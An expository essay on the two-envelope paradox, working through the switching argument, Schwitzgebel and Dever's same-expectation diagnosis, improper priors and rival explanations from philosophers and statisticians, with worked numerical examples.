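# Michael Huemer on the Two-Envelope Paradox

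## The puzzle and what would count as solving it

The two-envelope paradox, or exchange paradox, is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally under uncertainty. One of two indistinguishable envelopes holds twice as much money as the other. You pick one, and before you open it, someone offers to swap it for the other. A short calculation appears to show that you should accept, although you have no reason to think the other envelope is better. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2018) tries to solve this paradox and nine others in *Paradox Lost*.

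### The set-up

Somebody puts an amount S, unknown to you, in one envelope and 2S in another, shuffles them and lets you pick one. Let A be the amount in the envelope you picked and B the amount in the other. Then either A = S and B = 2S, or A = 2S and B = S. Your pick was arbitrary, so each case has probability ½, whatever the value of S.

The puzzle also assumes that you value money in proportion to its amount, so that $20 is worth twice as much to you as $10. Ackermans (2025) makes this assumption explicit in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, using dollars to represent utility, the decision theorist's measure of how good an outcome is for the person choosing.

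The *expected value* of an uncertain payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. In an example from Ackermans, you know that one envelope holds $50 and the other $100, but not which is which. The expected value of your envelope is then ½ × $50 + ½ × $100 = $75. An expected value need not equal any possible payoff, and here neither envelope contains $75. According to standard decision theory, you should take the option with the highest expected value. The usual justification is that over many repetitions your average winnings should come close to the expected value.

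A *conditional expected value*, written E(B | condition), is the expected value of B given that the condition holds. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether the two envelopes would hold $10 and $20 or $20 and $40. If your envelope holds $20, the other is equally likely to hold $10 or $40, so E(B | A = $20) = ½ × $10 + ½ × $40 = $25. If yours holds $10 or $40, the other must hold $20, so E(B | A = $10) = E(B | A = $40) = $20.

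You can calculate the unconditional expected value from the conditional ones by weighting each by the probability of its condition. In the example, your envelope holds $10, $20 or $40 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so E(B) = ¼ × $20 + ½ × $25 + ¼ × $20 = $22.50, which is also the expected value of your own envelope. The argument for swapping uses the same method of splitting a problem into cases, valuing each case and averaging.

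### The switching argument

The statistician Richard Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, lays out the reasoning in twelve steps. The first seven contain the calculation, and in slightly different words they run as follows:

1. Let A stand for the amount in the envelope you picked.
2. A is the smaller amount with probability ½ and the larger amount with probability ½.
3. The other envelope holds either 2A or A/2.
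4. It holds 2A if A is the smaller amount.
5. It holds A/2 if A is the larger amount.
6. So it holds 2A with probability ½ and A/2 with probability ½.
7. So its expected value is ½(2A) + ½(A/2) = 1.25A.

Since 1.25A is more than A, you should swap. The argument is quite intuitive even without the algebra. Schwitzgebel and Dever (2008) point out in *The Two Envelope Paradox and Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* that double or nothing is a fair bet, so double or half ought to be better than fair.

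The conclusion is still absurd, because you have exactly the same information about both envelopes. If you had picked the other one, you could have used the same seven steps to conclude that the envelope you now hold was the better one.

After you swap, you hold B, and by the same reasoning the envelope you gave away is worth 1.25B. It follows, in Gill's remaining steps, that you should swap back and then keep swapping without end. Combining the two results makes your original envelope worth 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, times the amount it contains, even though its contents haven't changed. A person who trusted the argument would pay a small fee for each swap indefinitely.

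The contradiction arises even without swapping. In *The two-envelope paradox and inference from an unknown*, Jeff Speaks (2002) gives a matching argument that starts with the other envelope. Whatever amount B it holds, yours holds 2B or B/2 with equal probability. The expected value of keeping yours is therefore 1.25B, against B for swapping, so you should keep it. The same person thus has equally good arguments for swapping and for keeping, at the same time and with the same information.

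If S is the smaller amount, your envelope holds S or 2S with equal probability, so its expected value is ½S + ½(2S) = 1.5S. The other envelope has the same expected value, so swapping gains you nothing on average. Schwitzgebel and Dever do the same calculation with a different letter, and everyone agrees about it. The puzzle is that the calculation favoring swapping uses the same rule of averaging but gives a different answer.

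### Deciding with the envelope closed or open

So far you have decided without looking in your envelope, which is the *closed version* of the puzzle. In the *open version* you look first. Speaks supposes that you find $20. The other envelope then holds $40 or $10, and if you regard these as equally likely, its expected value is $25, so you should swap. This may or may not be good advice, but it isn't obviously absurd, because you now know how much one envelope holds and not the other. That removes the symmetry that made the advice to swap ridiculous in the closed version.

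Speaks also describes a reverse case, in which you see that the envelope you did not pick holds $20. By the same arithmetic, your own unopened envelope is worth $25, so you should be willing to pay $4 to keep it.

The argument for swapping in the open version seems to carry over to the closed one. If you would want to swap after seeing $20, $10, $400, or any other sum, it seems you can decide to swap without looking. But by the same reasoning, if you would keep your own envelope whatever you saw in the other one, it seems you should decide to keep it now. Speaks concludes that only the closed version is clearly paradoxical, because it is the only one in which we know in advance that the argument is unsound.

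How far you should trust the advice in the open version depends on whether the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half the amount you have seen. In the coin-toss example above, the two were equally likely if you found $20 but not if you found $40. Schwitzgebel and Dever report a general consensus that whether to swap depends on what you see, and that only odd probability assignments would have you swap no matter what. They focus on the closed version, as must anyone who wants to know what is wrong with the seven steps, because those steps don't use any particular sum.

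### Neckties, cards and wallets

Early versions of the puzzle did not involve envelopes. In *Mathematical Recreations* (1942), the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described two men who each claim to have the finer necktie. A third person judges, and the winner must give his tie to the loser. Each man reasons that he may lose his own tie but may also gain a better one, so the contest favours him, but it cannot favour both. J. E. Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953) describes an infinite pack of cards with consecutive numbers on their two sides. There are ten times as many cards at each step up, so when two players look at opposite sides of a card, each thinks the other has probably seen the higher number. Littlewood credited the problem to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In 1982 Martin Gardner, the American writer on recreational mathematics, replaced the neckties with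 wallets.

The envelope version of the puzzle appeared at the end of the 1980s. *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, by the economist Barry Nalebuff, discusses readers' answers to a puzzle he had set in 1988. In his main version, you put some money in an envelope for Ali and toss a coin to decide whether Baba's envelope gets twice as much or half. Ali and Baba look inside their own envelopes and may trade if both agree. Each calculates an expected gain of 25 per cent from trading, although a trade only moves money between them. What Nalebuff calls the "original" version has no such coin toss. One envelope holds twice as much as the other, and nobody says which.

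If Ali knows how you filled the envelopes, her calculation is correct. Whatever amount she holds, the coin made it equally likely that Baba has double or half that amount, so her expected gain from taking his envelope would be 25 per cent if she did not need his consent. The same calculation fails for Baba because the coin determined the amount in his envelope, not hers. It also fails in the standard puzzle, where both amounts were fixed before you picked and chance decided only which one you got.

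### Huemer's book and what a solution must do

*Paradox Lost* has three parts, on semantic paradoxes, paradoxes of rational choice and paradoxes of probability. "The Two Envelopes" is chapter 7, the last in the second part. It follows the self-torturer, who accepts a life of agony through a series of choices that each seemed reasonable; Newcomb's problem, in which the calculation of expected profit seems to favour an unknown sum over the same sum plus $1000; and the surprise quiz, which a professor apparently cannot give on any day and therefore can give on any day. The chapter could have gone into the part on probability, since the argument depends on a claim about equal chances. But it fits with the other three because the absurdity lies in its advice about what to do.

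For Huemer, a paradox is a case of seemingly compelling reasoning that leads to an absurd conclusion. If the reasoning were obviously bad, the conclusion would just be a mistake, and there would be nothing to explain. A solution must therefore identify the false step and explain it in a way that makes it stop looking valid.

A well-known "proof" that 2 = 1 illustrates the point. It starts from two equal numbers, neither of them zero:

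1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b² from both sides)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factorise)
5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. 2b = b (replace a with b)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

One can find the bad step by substituting 1 for both a and b. Line 4 becomes 0 = 0 and line 5 becomes 2 = 1, so the error is in the step between them. Someone who knew only this might still be puzzled, because dividing both sides of an equation by the same thing is usually valid. Here, though, the divisor a − b is zero, and one cannot divide by zero. Two times zero equals one times zero, but it doesn't follow that two equals one. Someone who understands this no longer finds the step, or the proof, convincing.

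The calculation that gives 1.5S for each envelope is like putting 1 for a and b. It shows that something has gone wrong, but the wrong step still looks as good as before. Gill likewise insists that the problem is to explain what is wrong with the argument for swapping, which a correct proof that swapping is pointless does not do. Gardner had the same difficulty with his wallet game. He knew that the game favoured neither player but admitted, in a passage that Nalebuff quotes, that he could find no simple way to make clear what was wrong with the players' reasoning.

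A good explanation must also not reject sound reasoning. Ackermans says that people expect a diagnosis to show why this argument fails while similar arguments that seem correct do not. Ali's calculation is a useful test. She also writes the amount in the other envelope as 2A or A/2, gives each a probability of ½, and correctly gets 1.25A. A ban on describing one envelope as a multiple of the other would block the paradox, but it would also rule out Ali's calculation and wouldn't explain how the two arguments differ.

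Gill doubts that the argument has a single bad step. The argument is informal, its imaginary author never says exactly which expected value he is trying to compute, and different ways of filling in the gaps put the error in different places. If Gill is right, the standard still applies but is harder to meet, because an explanation would have to remove the argument's appeal on every reasonable reading rather than identify a single error such as a division by zero.

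Huemer wants to solve his paradoxes while preserving standard decision theory and classical logic, on which every proposition is either true or false and no contradiction is true. So he cannot accept that each envelope is better than the other, or give up the rule that you should prefer the higher expected value. Giving up that rule is more tempting in some versions of the puzzle, where the expected values are infinite. In the ordinary closed version there is little need to do so, because the first thing to suspect is how the seven steps use the letter A.

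## What goes wrong in the calculation for switching

In the seventh step of the switching argument, you average 2A and A/2 as though A stood for the same amount in both. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Dever locate the error there, and the explanation below is theirs. Huemer's own explanation, in chapter 7 of *Paradox Lost*, may differ.

### One letter, two averages

Suppose you know that the envelopes hold $10 and $20, but not which is which. If you picked the smaller amount, A is $10 and the other envelope holds 2A, or $20. If you picked the larger amount, A is $20 and the other envelope holds A/2, or $10. The expected value of the other envelope is therefore

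½ × (2 × $10) + ½ × (½ × $20) = $10 + $5 = $15.

Yours is worth ½ × $10 + ½ × $20 = $15 as well, so you have no reason to swap.

The switching argument uses the same cases and probabilities but gives the other envelope an expected value of 1.25A. If A has to be a single amount, the obvious candidate is the expected value of your envelope, $15, which makes 1.25A equal to $18.75. This figure is the average of double $15 and half $15. But you have only $10 when the other envelope holds double, and $20 when it holds half. Doubling $15 therefore overstates the other envelope's contents by $10, while halving $15 understates them by only $2.50. The average overstatement is $3.75, which is the entire apparent gain from switching.

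The same thing happens when you don't know the amounts. Your pick was arbitrary, so it tells you nothing about S. The expected value of A is E(S) if you picked the smaller amount and 2E(S) if you picked the larger. Schwitzgebel and Dever say only that you would expect less in your envelope if you knew it was the one with less. Gill, who calls them the clearest exponents of this diagnosis, adds that you would expect exactly half as much. So

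E(B) = ½ × 2E(S) + ½ × ½ × 2E(S) = 1.5E(S),

which is also the expected value of your own envelope. In the earlier example, where a coin toss decided between $10 and $20 and $20 and $40, E(S) is $15. A then averages $15 when it is the smaller amount and $30 when it is the larger, and the other envelope is worth ½ × $30 + ½ × $15 = $22.50, the same as yours.

### The same-expectation constraint

Schwitzgebel and Dever turn this into a general rule about variables. When you work out an expected value case by case, they propose, you may use a variable X if it has the same expected value in every case:

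E(X | each case) = E(X).

They add that the payoff in each case must be a linear function of X, meaning a fixed multiple of X plus a constant. The multiple and the constant can differ from case to case.

The proof is short. Let Y be the payoff, and suppose that case i has probability Pᵢ and pays mᵢX + bᵢ. Then, adding up over all the cases,

E(Y) = Σ Pᵢ × [mᵢE(X | case i) + bᵢ].

This holds whether or not X satisfies the constraint. If X does satisfy it, you can replace every E(X | case i) with E(X), even without knowing what E(X) is. Only then can you add up the terms in X as if they were multiples of one number, as you do when you simplify ½X + ½(2X) to 1.5X. Schwitzgebel and Dever offer this as a way to tell when a convenient shortcut is safe, not as new mathematics.

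The calculation in terms of S passes the test. The smaller amount has the same expected value whether you are holding it or not, and the other envelope contains 2S if you hold S and S if you hold 2S. So you can value both envelopes at 1.5S. The calculation in terms of A fails because the expected value of A is twice as high in one case as in the other. Doubling and halving are linear, so the switching argument violates only the same-expectation constraint.

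The linearity condition prevents a different mistake. *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* (Schwitzgebel and Dever 2004) gives an example in which someone tosses a coin and puts $10 in an envelope if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the envelope gets $0 or $20, with equal probability. You can choose a wager that pays the contents on heads and the square of the contents on tails, or one that does the reverse. The amount in the envelope, X, averages $10 on either result, so it satisfies the same-expectation constraint, and the formula ½X + ½X² gives $55 for both wagers. That is correct for the wager that squares on heads, but the one that squares on tails is worth $105. The possible squares on tails, 0 and 400, average 200, while the formula uses the square of the average, which is 100.

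### Two wagers on one envelope

Schwitzgebel and Dever use another example to make the error in the switching argument easier to see. An envelope holds $1, $2, $10 or $20, with equal probability. You choose between two wagers, which the table calls "low" and "high" after the amounts they double.

| Contents | Low wager pays | High wager pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | $1 |
| $2 | $4 | $2 |
| $10 | $10 | $20 |
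| $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Expected value | $9 | $15.75 |

It is obviously better to double $10 or $20 than to double $1 or $2. But if X is the amount in the envelope, each wager gives you a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of 2X. Each therefore seems to be worth 1.5X, which would mean you should not care which you get.

X averages $1.50 when the envelope holds a small amount and $15 when it holds a large one. Its overall average is $8.25, so the formula values both wagers at about $12.38, which is too high for the low wager and too low for the high one. In the two-envelope puzzle, the other envelope is like the low wager because it holds double only when yours holds the smaller amount.

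A similar example shows how the mistake can cost you money. An envelope holds $1, $2, $3 or $4, with equal probability. You can either take $3.50 or open the envelope. If you open it, you get double the contents if they are $1 or $2, and just the contents if they are $3 or $4. The formula again gives 1.5X. Since X averages $2.50, opening the envelope seems worth $3.75, so you turn down the $3.50. In fact, the possible payoffs are $2, $4, $3 and $4, which average $3.25.

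### When a coin fills the second envelope

The formula ½(2A) + ½(A/2) is sometimes correct. Schwitzgebel and Dever point out in *The Two Envelope Paradox* that you would do essentially the same calculation for a coin flip that doubles or halves your money. In Nalebuff's puzzle, Ali's envelope already contains A when a coin toss determines whether the other envelope gets 2A (heads) or A/2 (tails). The toss is independent of the amount in Ali's envelope, so A has the same expected value on heads as on tails. The calculation therefore satisfies the constraint, and Ali should swap.

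To compare this with the standard puzzle, suppose that your envelope is equally likely to hold $10 or $20. If it holds $10, the coin determines whether the other envelope holds $20 or $5. If it holds $20, the other holds $40 or $10. These four amounts are equally likely, so the other envelope holds $18.75 on average. The same figure was wrong when the envelopes were known to hold $10 and $20.

In both set-ups, your envelope is equally likely to hold $10 or $20, and the other is equally likely to hold double or half what yours does. But in the standard puzzle, the other envelope always holds double if yours holds $10 and half if yours holds $20. With the coin, double and half are equally likely whichever amount you have.

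The constraint also explains why Baba, whose amount depended on the coin flip, is wrong to value Ali's envelope at 1.25 times his own amount, B. B breaks the constraint because, for any given amount in Ali's envelope, it is four times as large on heads as on tails. If Ali has $10, Baba has $20 or $5, which averages $12.50, so his formula would on average value her $10 at about $15.63. If he uses the right amount in each case, he gets ½ × (½ × $20) + ½ × (2 × $5) = $10.

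### The case against stricter rules

Other philosophers had already proposed restrictions that would block the switching argument. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy discuss the puzzle in *The Two Envelope 'Paradox'* (1994), assuming that the world contains only a finite amount of money. As Schwitzgebel and Dever understand their rule, you may use ½(2A) + ½(A/2) only if, for every possible value of A, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half that value. The envelopes filled by a coin meet this condition, but the $10 and $20 envelopes don't, because if A is $10 the other envelope must hold $20.

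The rule therefore gives the right answer in both envelope cases, but Schwitzgebel and Dever object that it also forbids sound calculations elsewhere. In one of their examples, you are about to mug Mary when someone else comes around the corner, equally likely to be Terri or Geri. Terri usually carries about half as much money as Mary, and Geri about twice as much. If X is the amount Mary has, you can expect to get ½(½X) + ½(2X) = 1.25X from the newcomer, so you would do better to mug the newcomer instead.

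The calculation works as long as the averages have the right proportions and you would expect Mary to have the same amount whoever comes around the corner. Terri need not have exactly half of whatever Mary has. She might always have $101.23 when Mary has $84.57, which cannot be divided into two equal sums of whole cents. Geri could sometimes have the same as Mary and sometimes four times as much, but never exactly twice as much. Schwitzgebel and Dever's 2004 paper required the payoff to be a linear function of X in every outcome, which this example would fail. Their 2008 proof requires only that the averages be related in this way.

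In another example, you toss a coin and draw a card numbered 0, 2 or 4 on heads, or 1 or 3 on tails. Let X be the number on the card. One wager pays X/2 dollars on heads and X + 2 on tails. The other pays 0.7X + 1 on heads and 0.7X on tails. Once you see the card, you know how the coin landed, so heads and tails are not equally likely given any card. But the cards average 2 on both heads and tails, so you can still value the wagers at 0.75X + 1 and 0.7X + 0.5, and see that the first is worth more without listing the payoffs. The payoffs average $2.50 and $1.90, which match the formulas when X is 2.

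The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a still stricter rule in 1995, which Schwitzgebel and Dever take to allow such a variable only when it is a true constant. They describe a sealed envelope whose contents you can bet on a double-or-half coin toss. The envelope will contain an odd number of cents if you decline the bet and an even number if you accept, but you have no reason to expect more money in one case than in the other. Before you decide, there is no fact about how much the envelope will contain, so X is not a constant, but you can still see that accepting is worth 1.25 times as much as declining.

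If the expected values are finite, any calculation that satisfies the rule attributed to Jackson, Menzies and Oppy also satisfies the same-expectation constraint. If double and half are equally likely whatever A is, then which of them is the case is independent of A, so learning it doesn't change A's expected value. The reverse does not hold, as the cards show. You can avoid mistakes by following the stricter rule, but you then have to work through some problems one amount at a time. Schwitzgebel and Dever have met purists who think that this is the only correct method anyway. But often you have a fair idea of the averages but no idea of the probability of each amount, as you might with Mary's purse. The same-expectation constraint is more useful in those cases, and it also comes closer to identifying what was wrong with the switching argument.

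### Wrong or only unreliable?

Schwitzgebel and Dever say that a calculation that breaks their constraint has "no guarantee" of giving the right result, but it still can. Suppose an envelope contains X, which is $1, $2, $10 or $20, and a wager pays double that amount. X has different averages for the small and large amounts, but ½(2X) + ½(2X) = 2X is correct because the wager doubles X in both cases. They also allow the constraint to fail in a case where you receive a fixed sum, since that payoff doesn't depend on X.

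For two equally likely cases, you can work out exactly how large the error is. Let the payoffs be m₁X and m₂X, and let X average x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other. The true expected value is ½m₁x₁ + ½m₂x₂. The shortcut multiplies the average of m₁ and m₂ by the average of x₁ and x₂, and the result exceeds the true value by

¼(m₁ − m₂)(x₂ − x₁).

This error is zero only if the two multipliers are the same or the two averages are the same. In the switching argument, the multipliers are 2 and ½ and the averages are E(S) and 2E(S), so the shortcut is too high by 0.375E(S). If S is $10, the error is $3.75, as before. The switching argument is therefore always wrong when the expected values are finite.

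A wrong figure can still lead to the right choice. If the sure payment in the example with $1, $2, $3 and $4 had been $3 instead of $3.50, the shortcut would have led you to open the envelope, which would have been the right choice. In the two-envelope puzzle, the envelopes are equally good, so any error makes one look better and gives the wrong answer.

Mahtani (2024) also draws a general restriction from the puzzle, which she describes in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*. It applies to decision tables, which list what each choice would give you in each possible case. According to Ackermans, she requires a description such as "the amount in envelope A" to have the same expected value in every column of the table. He objects that whether a description passes depends on how you draw the table, since any description passes if a single column covers every possibility. He also objects that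 the rule allows some bad tables when the expected values are infinite. Schwitzgebel and Dever have an answer to the first objection, which is that a one-column table would need a single linear formula for the amount in the other envelope in terms of the amount in A, and "double or half" is not one.

Ackermans repairs the rule by treating the variable as a unit of measurement. He proves that you can compare two options in units of Z if you can divide the possibilities into cases that meet two conditions. Within each case, each option must be worth a constant number of units of Z, and Z must have the same finite, nonzero expected value in every case. Measuring in Z then divides both options' expected values by the same number, so the better option stays better. The total A + B meets both conditions. You hold one third or two thirds of it, with equal probability, and its expected value is the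 same in both cases, so each envelope's expected value is half that of the total. A fails as a unit for the reason Schwitzgebel and Dever give.

### Does the explanation remove the puzzle?

Huemer requires a solution to identify the false step and explain it so that it no longer looks valid. On Schwitzgebel and Dever's account, the first six steps can all be true. With $10 and $20 in the envelopes, the other envelope holds 2A with probability ½ and A/2 with probability ½. The error is in the seventh step, which combines the two terms into 1.25A. This resembles dividing by a − b in the "proof" that 2 = 1. Both operations are usually harmless, and we can state when each one fails. The explanation also doesn't rule out Ali's calculation, which is sound.

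It can also explain why the argument is intuitively appealing. Going from $10 to $20 is a gain of 100 per cent and going from $20 to $10 is a loss of 50 per cent, so the average gain is 25 per cent. One of Nalebuff's readers, Lawrence Waldman, suggested that this was why there was no paradox, and Nalebuff agreed that before the envelopes are opened, both people expect a gain of 25 per cent but no gain in money. Double or half sounds better than a fair bet because we imagine staking the same sum either way, but with envelopes containing $10 and $20, you either gain or lose $10.

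The explanation works less well for someone who insists that A is the particular sum now in the envelope, which can't differ between the two cases. Schwitzgebel and Dever assume that A is a random variable, a quantity that can take different values with different probabilities. For anyone who doubts this, they suggest imagining that someone you trust completely has told you the probability of every amount from one cent to $20 trillion. This makes it reasonable to give A an expected value, but A could still stand for the actual sum. A fixed sum has the same expected value in every case, so on that reading the switching argument satisfies the constraint.

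Gill finds that philosophers, including Schwitzgebel and Dever, tend to read the argument as an attempt to calculate E(B), while probabilists and statisticians tend to read it as an attempt to calculate E(B | A), with the amount in your envelope held fixed. On the second reading, the error must be in the probabilities. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20 and A is fixed at $10, the other envelope must contain $20, so the even chances in step 6 are wrong.

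## Rival explanations of the error

If A stands for a particular amount, step 6 of the switching argument means that once you know your envelope holds that amount, the other is equally likely to hold double or half. This can be true of some amounts, but the argument works only if it is true of every amount your envelope could hold, and no proper probability distribution allows that.

### Why the chances cannot always be even

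Your *prior* is the set of probabilities you give to the possible amounts before you pick or look. Your envelope can come to hold an amount a in two ways. Either S is a and you picked the smaller amount, or S is a/2 and you picked the larger. Because your pick was arbitrary, these have probabilities ½P(S = a) and ½P(S = a/2). Given that you hold a, the other envelope therefore holds double with probability

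P(S = a) / [P(S = a) + P(S = a/2)].

This is ½ only if S is as likely to be a as to be a/2.

Suppose that S could be $10, with probability p. Your envelope could then hold $20, and the other envelope would be equally likely to hold $10 or $40 only if S = $20 also has probability p. But in that case your envelope could hold $40, so S = $40 must have probability p too, and so on without end. However small p is, infinitely many probabilities of p add up to infinity, and probabilities have to add up to 1. Weights that cannot sum to 1 are called an *improper prior*. Some proper priors still favour swapping at every amount, though only when the expected amounts are infinite, so the proof doesn't show that swapping must look bad at some amount.

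If the amounts can be any positive number, giving them all equal weight would also fail to produce the even chances that step 6 needs. David Chalmers, in *The Two-Envelope Paradox: A Complete Analysis?* (1994), takes a case in which S is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1000. If you find $100, to the nearest dollar, the other envelope is twice as likely to hold about $200 as about $50. It holds about $200 if S is between $99.50 and $100.50, and about $50 if S is between $49.75 and $50.25, a range half as wide. For the chances to be even, S must be as likely to lie between $4 and $8 as between $8 and $16, and so on without end, which again makes the prior improper.

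Gill's proof covers any two unequal amounts, so it also applies to neckties and wallets. Suppose A, the amount in your envelope, and B, the amount in the other, have finite expected values. If A is the larger amount, you expect it to be more than B. By symmetry, your expectation of B when A is larger equals your expectation of A when A is smaller. So you expect more in your envelope when it holds the larger amount than when it holds the smaller, which means that A is not independent of whether it is the smaller amount. Independence is symmetric, so there must be values of A that would change the probability that yours is the smaller amount. When the expected values are infinite, Gill first converts A and B to bounded numbers that keep the same order, and the same argument applies.

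### A bounded example

If S is equally likely to be $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $512, your envelope holds one of eleven amounts.

| Your envelope holds | Probability | Average in the other | Average gain from swapping | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/20 | $2 | $1 | $0.05 |
| $2 to $512 (nine amounts) | 1/10 each | 1.25 times yours | a quarter of yours | $25.55 in total |
| $1024 | 1/20 | $512 | −$512 | −$25.60 |

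Swapping gains money on average at ten of the eleven amounts, but the loss at $1024 exactly cancels those gains. You can avoid that loss and keep the gains only if you look first. You should then swap unless you see $1024, which earns $25.60 more on average than always keeping.

In this example, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half your amount nine times out of ten, so step 6 is nearly right. But the resulting error is large. Your envelope has an expected value of $153.45, and the switching argument predicts an average gain of a quarter of that, or $38.36. Nearly all of the error comes from the case in which your envelope holds $1024. The argument then predicts a gain of $256, but you lose $512.

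Schwitzgebel and Dever's diagnosis gives the same figure. E(S) is $102.30 here, so the overstatement of 0.375E(S) comes to $38.36. One explanation is that the average of A differs between the double and half cases, and the other is that the chances of double and half vary with A. They differ on step 6 only because each relies on a different reading of it. The step is true if it means that your envelope is as likely to hold the smaller amount as the larger, but false if it means that, whatever your envelope holds, the other is as likely to hold double as half.

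Jackson, Menzies and Oppy gave the second explanation, based on their assumption that the money supply is finite. Chalmers replies that this limit is a practical fact, so the mathematical puzzle remains for anyone willing to imagine unlimited sums. The proof above does not depend on such a limit.

De Canson (2017), in *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes*, objects that the error is unrelated to whether the amounts are limited. She describes a case in which your envelope holds $2 or $4 and the other is equally likely to hold double or half. All the amounts are between $1 and $8, but your envelope is worth $3 on average and the other $3.75. If you add the cases where yours holds $1 and the other $2, and where yours holds $8 and the other $4, and make all six equally likely, both are worth $3.50. De Canson thinks the error is leaving out such cases. Every amount that the other envelope might hold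 must also be one that yours might hold, and someone who starts with "let x be the amount in mine" overlooks this requirement.

Her first case shows that swapping can be favourable when the amounts are bounded, but only because the envelopes are not alike. Her requirement is also not enough, even with the further conditions that one envelope always holds twice as much as the other and that each is equally likely to hold more. Suppose there is a 98% chance that yours holds $2, in which case the other is equally likely to hold $1 or $4. There is a 1% chance that yours holds $1 and the other $2, and a 1% chance that yours holds $4 and the other $2. This meets all her conditions, but the expected value of yours is $2.01 and that of the other is $2.49. Real symmetry requires each pair of amounts to be equally likely in either order, which is a condition on probabilities after all.

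### Ackermans's separate arguments

Ackermans thinks the informal wording hides several arguments, and he states four of them in formal probability theory. One depends on infinite expected amounts, and the other three differ in what the letter stands for.

In what Huemer calls the naive argument, x is the actual amount in your envelope, and the first mistake is to say that your envelope's expected value is x. The actual amount and the expected value could happen to be equal, but the argument would still fail. Both envelopes have the same expected value, so the other envelope's would also be x, not 1.25x.

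The *ratio argument* uses your envelope as a unit of measurement. Your envelope always holds exactly one of these units, while the other holds two or one half, so

E(B/A) = ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25.

If A and B are the amounts in the two envelopes, E(B/A) is 1.25, and by symmetry so is E(A/B). If an expected ratio above 1 were a reason to prefer an envelope, you would have equal reason to prefer each to the other. B/A measures B in units of A, so with $10 and $20 in the envelopes, it is 2 when A is $10 and ½ when A is $20. Averaging 2 and ½ treats a unit worth $10 as equal to a unit worth $20. The ratio that matters for your decision is the ratio of the expected values, E(B)/E(A), which is 1.

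Using a varying unit is not always a mistake. As Ackermans notes, people calculate in dollars without knowing exactly what a dollar will be worth to them, and usually come to no harm. In the two-envelope case, the varying unit causes an error because it is larger exactly when the other envelope holds fewer units. This restates Schwitzgebel and Dever's diagnosis, which Ackermans describes as similar to his own, but he places the error one step later. In his view, 1.25 is the correct average ratio, and the mistake is deciding to swap because of it.

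The remaining argument addresses the objection that A is the one sum now in your envelope. If x is that sum, and the only possibilities considered are that the other envelope holds 2x or x/2, then x does not vary and so satisfies the same-expectation constraint. Ackermans accepts that the two possibilities are equally likely and that the other envelope's expected value is 1.25x, but denies that this bears on what you should do, because the "impoverished" list of possibilities leaves out your uncertainty about x.

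A list of possibilities that leaves out some uncertainty can be harmless. You can ask how likely it is that the President of the European Commission is a woman without listing the people who might hold the office. In the puzzle, though, the missing uncertainty affects the payoffs. If the amounts run from $1 to $200, swapping gains you $1 when you hold the lowest and loses you $100 when you hold the highest. A list that mentions only x doesn't separate these cases, so it can't count the loss as a hundred times the gain.

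Katz and Olin (2007), in *A Tale of Two Envelopes*, make a related objection to this version, that the two states do not exhaust the possibilities. If your envelope in fact holds $20, you have considered that the other might hold $10 or $40, but not that the $20 might, for all you know, have been in the other envelope. They conclude that the argument goes wrong before it assigns probabilities, whereas Jackson, Menzies and Oppy would say that the two chances are not equal. The choice between these diagnoses depends on whether the probability of "the other holds 2x" can differ from the probability of the same claim with a number in place of x.

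### Does the description change the probability?

In *The Two-Envelope Paradox, Nonstandard Expected Utility, and the Intensionality of Probability* (2000), the philosopher Terence Horgan says that the flaw is harder to diagnose than most people believe and that we can learn something about probability itself from it. "Intensionality" here means that the probability you should give a claim can depend on how the claim refers to its subject.

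Suppose that your envelope in the bounded example holds $1024. Before you look, you should give probability ½ to "the other envelope holds twice the amount in mine" and probability 0 to "the other envelope holds $2048". Twice the amount in yours is $2048, but you don't know that, so it isn't irrational to give the two statements different probabilities.

The publisher's summary of Horgan's later collection, *Essays on Paradoxes*, describes the consequences. You may have to assign a nonzero probability to something impossible, and one act may have several "non-standard" expected utilities at once, which can rank your options in incompatible ways. Calculated in terms of A, the other envelope is better; in terms of B, yours is better; and in terms of S, they are equal. Someone who accepts this still needs a rule for which ranking to follow. Horgan proposed one in 2000 but later called it inadequate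 in several respects.

In *Diagonal decision theory*, Fusco (2024) says that Horgan recommends stating outcomes in "epistemically rigid" terms, which stand for the same amount in every possibility you take seriously. She worries that this is very restrictive. De Canson raises a similar difficulty, which is that S, the smaller amount, can also stand for different amounts in different possibilities, yet the calculation that values each envelope at 1.5S is sound. Horgan gets round this by naming the larger of the two actual amounts "Heidi" and the smaller "Lois", then valuing both envelopes at ½Heidi + ½Lois, but De Canson sees no need for the names.

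She is right about S, which satisfies the same-expectation constraint even though it may vary. Fusco describes Mahtani's version of that constraint as a refinement of Horgan's strategy, so the two approaches are compatible up to a point. Horgan explains how step 6 can be true of the actual sum even when the corresponding claim about $1024 is false. But this does not explain why the description "the amount in mine" misleads you and "the smaller amount" does not. To explain that, one has to look at the averages.

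### The way somebody filled the envelopes

Priest and Restall (2008), in *Envelopes and Indifference*, trace the conflict to the principle of indifference, which tells you to give possibilities equal probabilities when you have no reason to favour any of them. They distinguish three ways to fill the envelopes. Somebody may choose S and let a coin decide which envelope gets it, fill yours first and let a coin decide whether the other gets double or half that amount, or fill the other first and do the same for yours. The calculation in terms of S is right for the first procedure, the one in terms of A for the second, and the one in terms of B for the third. The paradox comes from using the calculation in terms of A when somebody followed the first procedure.

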